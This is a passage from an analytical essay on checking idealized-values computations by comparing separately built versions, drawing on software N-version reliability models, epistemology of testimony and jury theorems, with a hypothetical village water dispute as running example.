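The community can deal with this by asking for every proposal the members would accept, or by having each version assess the other's answer. If the version that returned the fourth proposal also counts the seventh as acceptable to the members, the two answers did not really conflict. But the comparison then has to be strict, because a version that lists all eleven proposals as acceptable overlaps with every other version, and counting any overlap as agreement would again make agreement too easy.

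### What disagreement proves

If a question does have exactly one right output, disagreement proves something that agreement cannot. When two versions give different outputs, at least one of them must be wrong. Let *d* be the fraction of questions on which they disagree, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the fractions that each gets wrong. Every question in *d* adds to at least one version's errors, so

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*.

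If the versions disagree on 20 questions out of 100, their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one version is wrong 10% of the time or more. The disagreement doesn't show which version is worse, because one may be wrong on all 20 questions, or each may be wrong on ten. They may also both be wrong on any of the 80 questions where they agree.

If the two versions never disagree, *d* is zero, and the inequality puts no lower limit on their errors. It doesn't give an upper limit for any value of *d*. Both versions may be right every time or wrong every time, but their error rates must be equal, because each is wrong exactly when the other is. (More generally, the two rates can't differ by more than *d*.) Agreement can be evidence of correctness only with a further assumption about how likely the versions are to make the same mistakes.

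Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments in which the experimenters treated two versions as correct whenever their outputs agreed, so they could have missed any error that the versions shared.

Disagreement can be useful before anyone has built a system. Ramamoorthy and colleagues, whose work Knight and Leveson also describe, had two specifications written separately in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they were consistent. This let them find and repair faults before programming began. If one author had remembered the tenants and the other had not, a check like this might have exposed the omission.

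Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used disagreement to look for errors in programs written by large language models. They asked a model to write several programs for the same task, ran the programs on many inputs, and measured how often two of them, picked at random, gave different outputs. They call this rate incoherence, though it has nothing to do with coherence among people in CEV. Both programs come from the same model and so have the same expected error rate, which means the inequality above becomes

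incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If two randomly chosen programs differ on 20% of inputs, the model's error rate on that task is at least 10%.

They tested 16 models on two standard collections of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164). By default, each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on 1,000 generated inputs. The collections include reference solutions, so the researchers could check how many errors the method missed. On average, it detected 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model's programs made errors, and 66% of those in HumanEval. The method can't raise a false alarm if each input has one right output, although the researchers acknowledge that some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference solutions may be wrong.

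The tasks without any observed disagreement are the most relevant to idealized values. On those tasks, an average of 19% of outputs were wrong in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. So agreement was a good sign, but on MBPP the average error rate was still almost two-thirds of the rate across all tasks.

Comparing more programs and making them more varied both increased detection. With GPT-4o, one of the models, comparing two programs detected 40% of the MBPP tasks with errors, comparing ten detected 72% and comparing fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's outputs more varied, from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Using a hundred times as many test inputs raised it only from 68% to 74%. This may be because the model made many of the missed errors in almost every program, so extra inputs would not reveal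 them.

Valentin and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same model, which probably share more mistakes than systems built by separate teams would. The 16 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different rates. The inequality holds for any two versions, but the percentages are specific to these models and tasks.

### Stopping when versions disagree

With two versions there can't be a majority, so designers have to decide what happens when the outputs differ. On the Airbus A310, the two flap-control programs ran on different microprocessors that were not synchronized, and the system compared their outputs continuously. It disconnected only if the outputs differed by more than a set amount, and only after a preset delay. Backup procedures then allowed the aircraft to fly on and land safely. The set amount allows for harmless differences in arithmetic, and the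 delay presumably allows for brief differences in timing.

The designers of both this system and the Gothenburg railway signals had provided a safe state, which for the signals was red. Detecting that something was wrong was therefore enough, without identifying which program was at fault.

Yudkowsky wanted a young AI running CEV to stop in a similar way. When people's extrapolated wishes become too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt must fail "visibly and safely". This rule applies to uncertainty within one computation. It would not stop the AI when two versions each report a clear, strong wish for a different proposal, so comparing versions would add another reason to stop.

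The equivalent of the red signal is harder to identify for a computation of values. If the three versions disagree about the water and the community does nothing, it keeps the present division, which may leave the widow without water. Someone has to choose what happens during a pause, and the landowners may like a long pause more than the tenants do. The community would do better to agree on those arrangements before it sees any outputs, when nobody knows whom a pause will favour.

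A pause can cover only the disputed part. If every version gives each household enough to drink and they differ only about the fields, the community can supply the drinking water while it investigates the rest. Unlike a pilot, it has time to investigate. The teams can compare their intermediate figures to find out whether the disagreement comes from a missing record, a close comparison, or an ambiguous sentence in the specification. If it comes from a close comparison, the versions may never agree, and the members will have to choose between the proposals themselves.

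The rule for stopping could also depend on what is at stake. Yudkowsky thought preventing something should require less agreement among people than steering humanity towards a particular future. A designer could apply the same idea to versions by letting any one of them block an action. This would not stop a bad action that all the versions approve for the same mistaken reason, and it would stop some good ones. If three versions each wrongly object to 5% of good actions, independently of one another, together they would block about 14% of them. That may be acceptable when the action is draining the only marsh in the valley, but it would be a nuisance for routine work such as mending a ditch.

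## How far agreement should raise confidence

Suppose all three versions return the seventh proposal. Nothing triggers a pause, and the members have to decide how far to trust the answer.

### The argument from coincidence

Agreement can be strong evidence of correctness when the versions err independently. Suppose each of three versions is right 80% of the time, errs independently of the others and, when it errs, is equally likely to pick any of ten wrong proposals. Then all three will be right on about 51% of questions and will all pick the same wrong proposal on only one question in 12,500. When they match, they are therefore about 6,400 times as likely to be right as wrong.

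Philosophers of science often illustrate this no-coincidence argument with the work of the physicist Jean Perrin. At the start of the twentieth century, scientists still disputed whether atoms and molecules existed. Perrin described thirteen ways to determine Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Three came from his own experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He measured how the particles were distributed by height, how far they moved and how much they rotated. Other methods used quite different phenomena, such as the blue of the sky. The results agreed closely, and according to Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Perrin ended nearly a century of debate in about five years.

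A wrong method could have given almost any number. If thirteen wrong methods were each equally likely to give a result in any of ten orders of magnitude, the chance that all thirteen results would fall in the same one would be one in a trillion.

But Coko thinks this bare argument leaves out much of what made Perrin's case strong. The methods relied on different theories, some were very good individually, and in the end no discordant results remained unexplained. Philosophers also disagree about the purpose of the thirteen results. Robert Hudson argues that Perrin had one method he trusted, based on the heights of the particles, and used it to check the others. If Hudson is right, the example is less encouraging for idealized values, because there are no known correct answers to check them against.

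### Adding a shared error

The water calculation assumed that the versions err independently. A simple model shows what happens without that assumption. With probability *s*, a shared error makes all *N* versions give the same wrong answer. Otherwise they are independent, and each is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, with its wrong answers spread evenly over *m* alternatives. If all *N* versions agree, the probability that they are right is

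(1 − s)pᴺ / [(1 − s)pᴺ + s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ᴺ / mᴺ⁻¹].

The numerator is the probability that there is no shared error and every version is right. The denominator adds the two ways of agreeing on a wrong answer, which are a shared error and a coincidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *m* = 10, as in the water case, the results are:

| Versions that all agree | s = 0 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
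| 1 | 80% | 79% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 98% | 92% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 98% | 91% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 91% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 53% | 18% |

Without shared errors, three agreeing versions are enough for near-certainty. The number of possible wrong answers makes little difference. Even on a yes-or-no question, where wrong answers always match, three agreeing versions would be right 98% of the time. A shared error rate of 5% lowers confidence much more. At that rate, a second agreeing version still raises confidence a lot, but a third slightly lowers it, and twenty agreeing versions are probably wrong.

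Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and on 50 of them a shared error leads every version to the same wrong answer, however many versions there are. On the other 950, each version is independently right 80% of the time. Two versions are both right on about 608 of those 950 and give the same wrong answer on about 4, so they agree on about 662 of the 1,000 questions and are right on 608 of them. Twenty versions are all right on only about 11 of the 950, so they agree unanimously on about 61 questions, and 50 of those unanimous answers are shared errors.

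Even so, the extra versions did no harm. If the answer is a shared error, a community with only two versions would be 92% confident in it, while eighteen more would give the community good reason to doubt it. If there is no shared error, some of the twenty will probably dissent, and the members can then be more confident in the majority's answer. In this model, if nineteen versions chose the seventh proposal and one chose the fourth, the seventh would almost certainly be right, because a shared error would have affected all twenty. In practice, a shared error can affect most versions without affecting all of them. Nineteen teams might rely on the minutes of the community's meetings while the twentieth interviews the tenants, and the twentieth team's answer may then be more reliable.

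Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in several other settings. One is a police line-up, where witnesses separately try to identify a criminal. Using earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% if he is innocent. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness in a biased line-up has a 90% chance of picking him whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, the probability of guilt is about 94% after three witnesses all pick him. It never reaches 95%, and after thirteen unanimous witnesses it is only about 52%. Even if just one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

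The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict him. Gunn and colleagues argue that this rule makes statistical sense, since a unanimous vote may be a sign of biased proceedings. They acknowledge that their exact numbers are unlikely to be right, because the judges would have talked to one another.

In the line-up, confidence falls towards 50% rather than zero, because a biased procedure picks out the suspect whether or not he is guilty, and he is guilty half the time. Confidence can fall lower in the formula for versions because it counts only faults that produce a wrong answer. If *s* were instead the chance of a fault that makes every version return the same randomly chosen proposal, that proposal would still be right one time in eleven, and confidence would fall towards 9%.

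A milder fault leaves the results partly dependent on the truth. Gunn and colleagues show that confidence then falls for a while but eventually climbs back towards certainty, because enough weak evidence adds up. If the members' records are noisy, each version is less accurate but they don't all err in the same direction, so more versions can make up for the noise, though not for minutes that leave out the tenants.

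### Easy questions and the ceiling

The fall towards zero depends on the doubtful assumption that all questions without a shared error are equally hard. Some are easy. If the members ask whether every household should have enough to drink, any competent version will probably say yes, so agreement among twenty versions is no reason to worry.

So suppose that with probability *e* the question is easy and every version gets it right. With probability *s* there is a shared error, as before, and otherwise the versions are independent. As the number of versions grows, they will almost never agree on the questions in the independent group. Nearly all the remaining agreement comes from easy questions and shared errors, so confidence tends to

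e / (e + s).

If 30% of questions are easy and 5% produce a shared error, this limit is about 86%. Confidence falls from about 93% with two or three agreeing versions to 88% with ten and 86% with twenty.

The same reasoning applies beyond this particular model. For any set of versions, the odds that a unanimous answer is right equal the probability that they are all right divided by the probability that they all give the same wrong answer. Adding a version can reduce the second probability only where the new version would avoid a mistake the others share. If there is a 5% chance that every version the community could build would make the same error, unanimity can never justify more than 95% confidence.

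A case from cryptography shows how soon repetition can stop helping. Many security systems need large prime numbers, and a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most one time in four. Programmers therefore repeat the test until the theoretical chance of error is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues point out that a cosmic ray could flip one bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. They put the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 in ten trillion. After about 21 repetitions, this risk is larger than the risk of the test failing by chance, so more repetitions help very little. Error-correcting memory helps much more, because it reduces the chance of a fault that affects every repetition.

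The members' estimates of *e* and *s* depend on which questions they use. If their versions get 30% of all questions right because those questions are easy, that is little evidence about whether to pay the tenants for water they have already gone without. Among questions as hard as that one, perhaps 5% are easy for the versions and 5% produce a shared error, which makes the limit 50%.

### Estimating shared error for values

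To use these results, someone has to estimate *s*, and the versions' outputs alone are not enough to do that. Suppose twenty versions answer thousands of questions and are unanimous on 35% of them. If the model is right and each version gets 80% of the independent questions right, *e* and *s* add up to about 34%. But the outputs would look the same whether nearly all of that 34% came from easy questions or from shared errors. More questions would improve the estimate of the sum but wouldn't show how to divide it between *e* and *s*.

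The members could test the versions on questions with known answers. If the versions all gave the right answer to 60 such questions, the members could be about 95% confident that shared errors affect fewer than 5% of questions of that kind. They would need about 300 questions to get that figure below 1%. But questions with known answers tend to be easy, so shared errors are probably less common on them than on the questions that matter.

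The members could also borrow a rate from experiments on other systems. Researchers have measured shared errors in separately written programs and in AI models, though mostly on tasks with a clear specification and an answer key. Those rates are most relevant to whether the versions followed their specification. If the members want to know what they would choose on reflection, *s* must also include the chance that the specification is wrong. If they are 70% confident in the specification, that chance alone puts *s* at nearly 30%.

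They also can't avoid the problem by using the most optimistic estimate of *s*. Suppose they think *s* is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. For a single question, the formula uses the average, 10.5%, so three agreeing versions should make them about 81% confident, compared with 98% if they were sure that *s* was 1%. I think a range this wide is a fair guess for a kind of system that nobody has built. If so, how much agreement should raise their confidence depends mostly on the pessimistic end of the range.

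### Copies, audits and experts

In the model, a question either produces a shared error or leaves the versions fully independent. Philosophers of testimony have thought more about the cases in between, where one person's opinion partly depends on another's.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice should side with whichever view has more experts behind it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. If the guru says that a dam is safe, his followers will say so too, whether or not it is. So after hearing the guru, the novice learns nothing more about the dam from hearing even a hundred followers. This is true even if the guru is very reliable, which would make each follower as reliable as he is.

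The follower doesn't have to be a perfect copy. Suppose the second team adopts the first team's answer 40% of the time, without checking it, and on the other occasions says nothing. Its agreement is far from guaranteed, but it is just as likely when the first team is wrong as when it is right, so it is still worthless as extra evidence. What matters, on Goldman's account, is whether

P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong).

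If the second version would repeat a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one only 30% of the time, its agreement triples the odds that the first answer is right. Members who were 80% confident after the first version should then be about 92% confident.

The second person can meet this condition in two ways. She can reach the answer by an entirely separate route, as when two people witness the same event. Or she can listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. So a team that audits another team's work can add evidence even though the two are in contact, provided the audit would probably have found a mistake if there were one.

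Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that followers who are not independent can sometimes add evidence. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. One fairly natural way for a follower to add evidence is to choose well whom to follow. If a hundred engineers rely on one colleague's estimate of a dam's strength, their reliance is evidence that she is good at estimating, even if none of them has repeated her calculation. Similarly, if three teams separately choose the same records, the members have some reason to think the records are good. But respected sources can also contain errors, as Babbage's misprinted tables did.

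Goldman is also sceptical about relying on the number of experts on each side when they disagree. If two versions use the minutes of the meetings and return the seventh proposal, and one version uses interviews and returns the fourth, a majority vote picks the seventh. But the right choice depends on how good the minutes are compared with the interviews, which the vote doesn't take into account.

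### What majorities add

The best-known argument for majority votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member votes independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

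Both conclusions are controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that some later theorems support them from more plausible premises, while others imply that a small group can be best or that even an enormous one can be wrong.

A majority can still be reliable when votes are slightly dependent. Suppose each voter forms a view independently, then switches to an opinion leader's view with some fixed probability. If voters are right 80% of the time on their own and the leader is wrong, the majority of a very large group will still be right provided fewer than 37.5% of voters switch. If more switch, the majority will be wrong. In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed more generally that a majority can outperform a typical member if the average correlation between votes is low enough.

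A deeper problem, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2016), is that the two assumptions about the voters, independence and competence, tend to conflict. Suppose the jurors in a trial all see the same evidence. Given that evidence, their votes may well be independent. But if a guilty defendant is very good at seeming innocent, each juror will probably be wrong, so the assumption of competence fails. Over many trials, the jurors may be right more often than not, but then their votes aren't independent, because misleading evidence makes them all more likely to be wrong in the same trials.

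This can remove the benefit of numbers completely. Suppose each version is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other fifth, where the records are misleading. Its overall record is 80%. A huge group of such versions will almost always be right on the first sort of question and almost always wrong on the second, so its majority will also be right 80% of the time. (Eckhardt and Lee built a similar variation in difficulty into their model of failures in separately written programs.)

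### Building another version or asking again

If the members have money for one more result, they could either pay a fourth team to build another version or query an existing one again. Most people would choose the new team. That choice reflects what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence.

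Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that the thesis can fail. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless, and nobody knows which. In one example, a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. It predicts something that happens 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a useless one gives positive reports at random, 20% of the time. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the hypothesis's probability to 77%, while two from the same instrument raise it to 80%.

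This happens because a useless instrument of this kind would seldom give two positive reports in a row. Two positive reports from a single instrument therefore raise the probability that it is reliable from 20% to about 76%. With separate instruments, each gives only one positive report, so the probability that a given instrument is reliable rises only to about 46%. If *r* is the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the probability that a useless one gives a positive report, the single instrument gives stronger evidence whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. That requires both *a* and *r* to be below one half, so the exception applies only to instruments that are probably useless.

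It also depends on the odd assumption that a useless instrument reports at random, which Claveau (2013) objected to in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Someone who steps on a broken scale twice will probably see the same wrong number. If a useless instrument is instead permanently biased towards positive or negative reports, the answer to the example is reversed. The second report from the same instrument leaves the probability of the hypothesis at about 65%, while two separate instruments still raise it to 77%.

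Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, confirmed that when bias is permanent, reports from two instruments with independent faults are always better evidence than two reports from one instrument. But variety can also mean testing different predictions of a hypothesis, and this doesn't always help. Suppose the members think there is a 50% chance that, on reflection, they would care most about future generations. If they would, there is a 30% chance that they would accept a large reserve for dry years and an independent 30% chance that they would accept a ban on new wells. If they wouldn't, each chance is 10%. They have a single version, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, there is a 90% chance that it answers yes to every question.

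The version's first answer, that they would accept the reserve, raises the probability that they would care most about future generations from 50% to about 55%. Its second answer, that they would also accept the ban, lowers the probability to 52%. Both policies were unlikely to be acceptable, so the two answers mostly suggest that the version's answer is always yes. Asking about the reserve again instead would have left the probability at 55%. Claveau and Grenier also found that the thesis fails in some cases where the sources are probably reliable, and conclude that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

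Osimani and Landes (2021) model less extreme versions of both kinds of instrument in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. A reliable instrument sometimes makes random errors, and a biased one leans towards positive reports without always giving them. The thesis still fails, but in fewer cases than in the earlier models. The result depends on how each kind of instrument's rate of false positives compares with its rate of true positives. When biased instruments are very biased, which they regard as the realistic case, separate instruments are usually better.

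Most of the faults in the water case also persist across runs. A version that has lost the tenants' records will still lack them the next time someone runs it, and a simulation in which the most talkative agent wins will go on favouring talkative agents. Rerunning a version can show that its answer was partly due to chance, which is useful if it samples its answers from a language model. But to catch faults like the lost records, the members would do better to pay the fourth team, provided it doesn't get its records from the first three.

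## What independence requires

Even if a fourth team avoided the first three teams' records, worked in another valley and spoke to nobody until it had finished, its version might not fail independently of theirs. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complained that software builders used the word "independent" carelessly, saying that teams developed versions "independently" to create "independent" versions, which would then fail "independently". The word means something different each time, and keeping the teams apart guarantees only the first kind of independence.

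### Four conditions

Separate construction requires only that the teams do not communicate. Independent failure holds if, over the questions the community asks,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails).

Two versions are independent given the truth if, among questions with the same right answer, knowing one version's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The strictest condition is that the versions' answers have no common cause, meaning that nothing except the right answer affects both.

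Versions built by separate teams can still fail in related ways, for example if all the teams rely on the same minutes of the community's meetings. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that isolated developers often have similar educations, use the same reference books, and all receive any correction to the specification. They also doubt that complete isolation is always best. If one team notices that the specification omits the tenants, telling the others improves every version, though it may also spread that team's view of the problem.

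Versions can also fail independently without giving independent answers. Suppose the community asks many questions with eleven options each. Two versions run on unreliable computers, which crash at random on one question in five and otherwise return the right answer. The computers crash independently, so both versions fail on 4% of questions, as the formula requires. But both teams happened to program their versions to return the local council's recommendation after a crash, and on these questions the council always recommends a wrong option, equally likely to be any of the ten. When both computers crash, the wrong answers therefore match. If the right answer is the seventh option and one version returns the fourth, the council must have recommended the fourth, so the chance that the other version returns it rises from 2% to 20%. When these versions agree, they are right about 94% of the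 time, compared with 99.4% if each had picked its wrong answers separately at random.

Two versions can share a cause of error and still be independent given the truth. Suppose the community sends both teams the same slightly out-of-focus photographs of its records, and each team misreads some of the figures because of the blur. If every page is equally blurred and the misreadings are random, both versions will be less accurate, but a mistake in one wouldn't help predict what the other will return. If some pages were blurrier than others, both teams would make most of their mistakes on those pages, so their failures would tend to coincide.

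The strong results for agreement in the previous section depended on independence given the truth. The members can't arrange that directly, but they can have the computations built separately. How much this helps depends largely on whether some questions, like some of the photographs, are hard for everyone.

### How difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why we should not expect programs to fail independently even when they are built completely separately. They treated building a version as drawing one program at random from the population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Building two versions separately is then two independent draws. For each question *x*, let θ(x) be the proportion of programs in the population that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this the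 "intensity of coincident errors", but later writers call it the difficulty of the question.

Once the question is fixed, the two draws are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often they fail together overall, one averages this over all the questions:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would both fail if they failed independently. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, is positive unless every question is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

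Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two similar coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition slightly more likely. The excess comes entirely from the variation between conditions. If versions had the same 40% chance of failing on every question, they would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent.

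Littlewood explains the same effect with a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, all such pumps fail under some conditions and none fail under others, so the second pump adds no protection.

Suppose that 90% of the community's questions are easy, with θ = 0.01, and the other 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. The average failure rate is

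E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

If two versions failed independently, they would both fail with probability 0.059², or about 0.0035. According to the model, they both fail with probability

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025,

which is about seven times as often. In a thousand questions, that is about 25 coincident failures rather than three or four, and nearly all of them are on the hard questions. When one version fails, the other has a 43% chance of failing too, although it fails on only 6% of questions overall. For redundant hardware, the data Littlewood cites put a similar figure, the chance that a failure in one channel comes with a failure in the others from the same cause, between 7% and 40%.

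If these are yes-or-no questions, the answer both versions agree on is right about 97% of the time. This figure averages over very different cases. Agreed answers are right 99.99% of the time on easy questions but only half the time on hard ones, which is no better than chance.

The departure from independence can be much larger. In a small example from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), every possible program handles 99% of inputs correctly, yet two randomly chosen programs fail together 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that fail on only two inputs in ten thousand, where no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With the variation in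 difficulty they assumed between inputs, reaching that failure rate requires seventeen versions.

They also found that adding versions can eventually make a majority vote worse if more than half of all possible versions would get some of the same questions wrong, such as those with misleading records in the previous section. A fault in the specification is the extreme case. If the specification leaves out the tenants, every version that follows it faithfully will fail on each question where the tenants would change the result, so θ(x) is 1 among those versions.

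Versions can become more reliable without their failures becoming less dependent. Suppose the teams improve their versions until they fail on only one easy question in a thousand, but do no better on the hard ones. The probability of joint failure is still about 0.025, which is now almost ten times what independence would give. If the teams had instead halved the failure rate on the hard questions, joint failure would have fallen to about 0.006, between five and six times the figure for independence. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) looked at data from two experiments, neither designed to answer this question. In one, voting among three versions tended to reduce failures by a larger factor when the individual versions were more reliable. In the other, the trend was the opposite. They concluded that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible,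 to know in advance which will happen.

### A second method

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from the same population, as if all the teams worked in much the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to forced diversity, where teams must use different methods. Each method has its own population of possible programs and so its own difficulties. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the probabilities that versions built by methods A and B fail on question *x*, then

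P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both methods and negative if questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions built by different methods might fail together even less often than independent versions would.

Suppose method A is as before, and method B is just as good on average but finds a different 10% of questions hard. On each of these two groups of questions, one method fails half the time and the other fails one time in a hundred. On the remaining 80%, both fail one time in a hundred. The probability of joint failure is

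0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011.

That is less than a third of the figure expected under independence, and about 1/23 of the figure for two versions built by method A.

With method A alone, the community would need seven teams to do as well as one team using each method, even if only a failure by all seven versions counted as a joint failure. This is because each new method A team still fails on half of the hard questions, whereas a single team using method B nearly always gets them right. If the questions were harder, so that 90% of method A versions failed on them instead of half, it would take 38 method A teams to match one team using each method. If every method A version failed on them, no number of teams would be enough.

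A method doesn't need to have completely different weaknesses to be worth adding. Since (θA − θB)² can't be negative,

E[θAθB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

Two versions built by different methods fail together no more often than the average of two pairs that each use a single method. If pairs built by method A and pairs built by method B are equally reliable, mixing the methods either helps or makes no difference. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when a system fails only if every version fails, the versions should be spread as evenly as possible across equally good methods. A community that can build five versions and has three such methods should use two of them twice and the third once.

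Mixing methods may do harm if one is much worse than the other. Suppose versions built by method B fail on 80% of the questions that are hard for method B and 60% of those that are hard for method A. The methods have different weaknesses, but a mixed pair would fail together about 3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for two versions built by method A. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a developer would need quite detailed figures to know whether a different but inferior method was worth using, and that those figures are rarely available.

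They also warn that methods with different weaknesses can make a majority vote less reliable. For example, on a set of 100 yes-or-no questions, method A might always fail on questions 1 to 10, method B on 6 to 15, and method C on 1 to 5 and 11 to 15. Three versions built by method A would give a wrong majority on ten questions. One version built by each method would give a wrong majority on fifteen, since two of the three methods fail on each of them. But the three methods never all fail on the same question, so a community that acted only on unanimous answers would make no mistakes with the mixed set, though it would have to pause on those fifteen questions.

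It is uncertain how often difficulties differ in this helpful way. Littlewood and colleagues think that which questions are hard will always differ somewhat between two methods, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's result a worst case for methods of equal quality. But they expect the covariance to be positive in most cases, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative one in a real system. They knew of one data set with negatively correlated difficulties, which they described as rather contrived.

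### Which questions about values would be hard

To apply these models to idealized values, the members would like to know θ(x) for questions about the water, the canal and anything else they might ask about. Estimating it for ordinary software takes a large number of separately written programs. Estimating it for idealized values would also take the correct answers to compare their outputs against. The members can still consider what is likely to make a question difficult.

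A question is hard for the versions when many of them would be wrong about what the members would value on reflection. A question that people find hard may not be hard in this way. The farmers might argue about the canal for years, and every competent version might still predict correctly where they would end up.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people, is a likely source of such questions. Suppose the valley's water could support two hundred households in comfort or a thousand that barely manage. If the members judge by total welfare, the thousand may come out ahead. If they judge by average welfare, they should turn away a happy family that would be slightly worse off than its neighbours. Most people dislike both conclusions. On reflection, many members would have to give up a conviction they now hold, and which one might depend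 on details of their psychology that no version captures. If the versions err in different ways, their answers will at least differ, and the community will know to pause. The danger is that the versions all converge on the same theory, perhaps because totals are easy to compute.

Another hard question is whether an unfamiliar creature's interests count. Diverting more water to the fields would kill the eels in the lower river. Few members have wondered whether eels suffer, and nearly all local writing about eels is about catching them. A version would have to extrapolate how the members would regard eels from how they regard dogs and cattle, and the versions might all do this in the same way. They would have even less evidence about how the members would regard artificial minds. The specification probably doesn't mention eels, so it may not help either. Gaps like this are known to cause shared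 failures in software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of one program and traced many of the coincident failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

The record of what people think can be thin, as it is for the eels, or one-sided, as it is for the tenants. For most of history few people could write, so the surviving record overrepresents those who could. A one-sided record may be more dangerous than a thin one. When the record is thin, versions may give different answers, and a carefully built version may report that there is too little evidence to decide. But if there is plenty of evidence from the landowners and none from the tenants, every version can return the same wrong answer by a wide margin.

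The members also have some control over what share of the questions are hard, because the average covers only the questions they ask. If they settle the easy ones themselves and consult the versions only when stuck, perhaps half the questions will be hard. With the same difficulties as before, two versions that agree on a yes-or-no question would then be right about 83% of the time, instead of 97%.

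### Whether another method would find them easier

For the tenants, a different method is easy to find. A team could ignore the minutes, interview every household and hold meetings where the tenants speak first. This method would have its own weaknesses, since people may tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear, and a few weeks of meetings are a poor guide to what ten years of reflection would produce. But those weaknesses have little to do with who spoke at past meetings, so the questions that are hard for each method should be partly different.

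The eels are harder, but there may be a suitable method for them too. One team could predict the members' values from records of what they have said and chosen. Another could start from the reasons the members give for their views, such as why they think it wrong to hurt a dog, and use what biologists know about eels' nervous systems to work out whether those reasons apply to eels. The second team wouldn't need any record of what the members think about eels. It would probably do badly at predicting a farmer's attachment to the orchard his grandfather planted, because that attachment doesn't follow from any general reason. The first team might predict it easily from its records.

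It is hard to think of a method that would handle population ethics easily, because the members' own values conflict and every method has to start from those members. A method that uses records of people's views would have few to work with, and one that uses the reasons people give would reach conclusions they reject. A meeting of the members would probably end before they had resolved the conflict.

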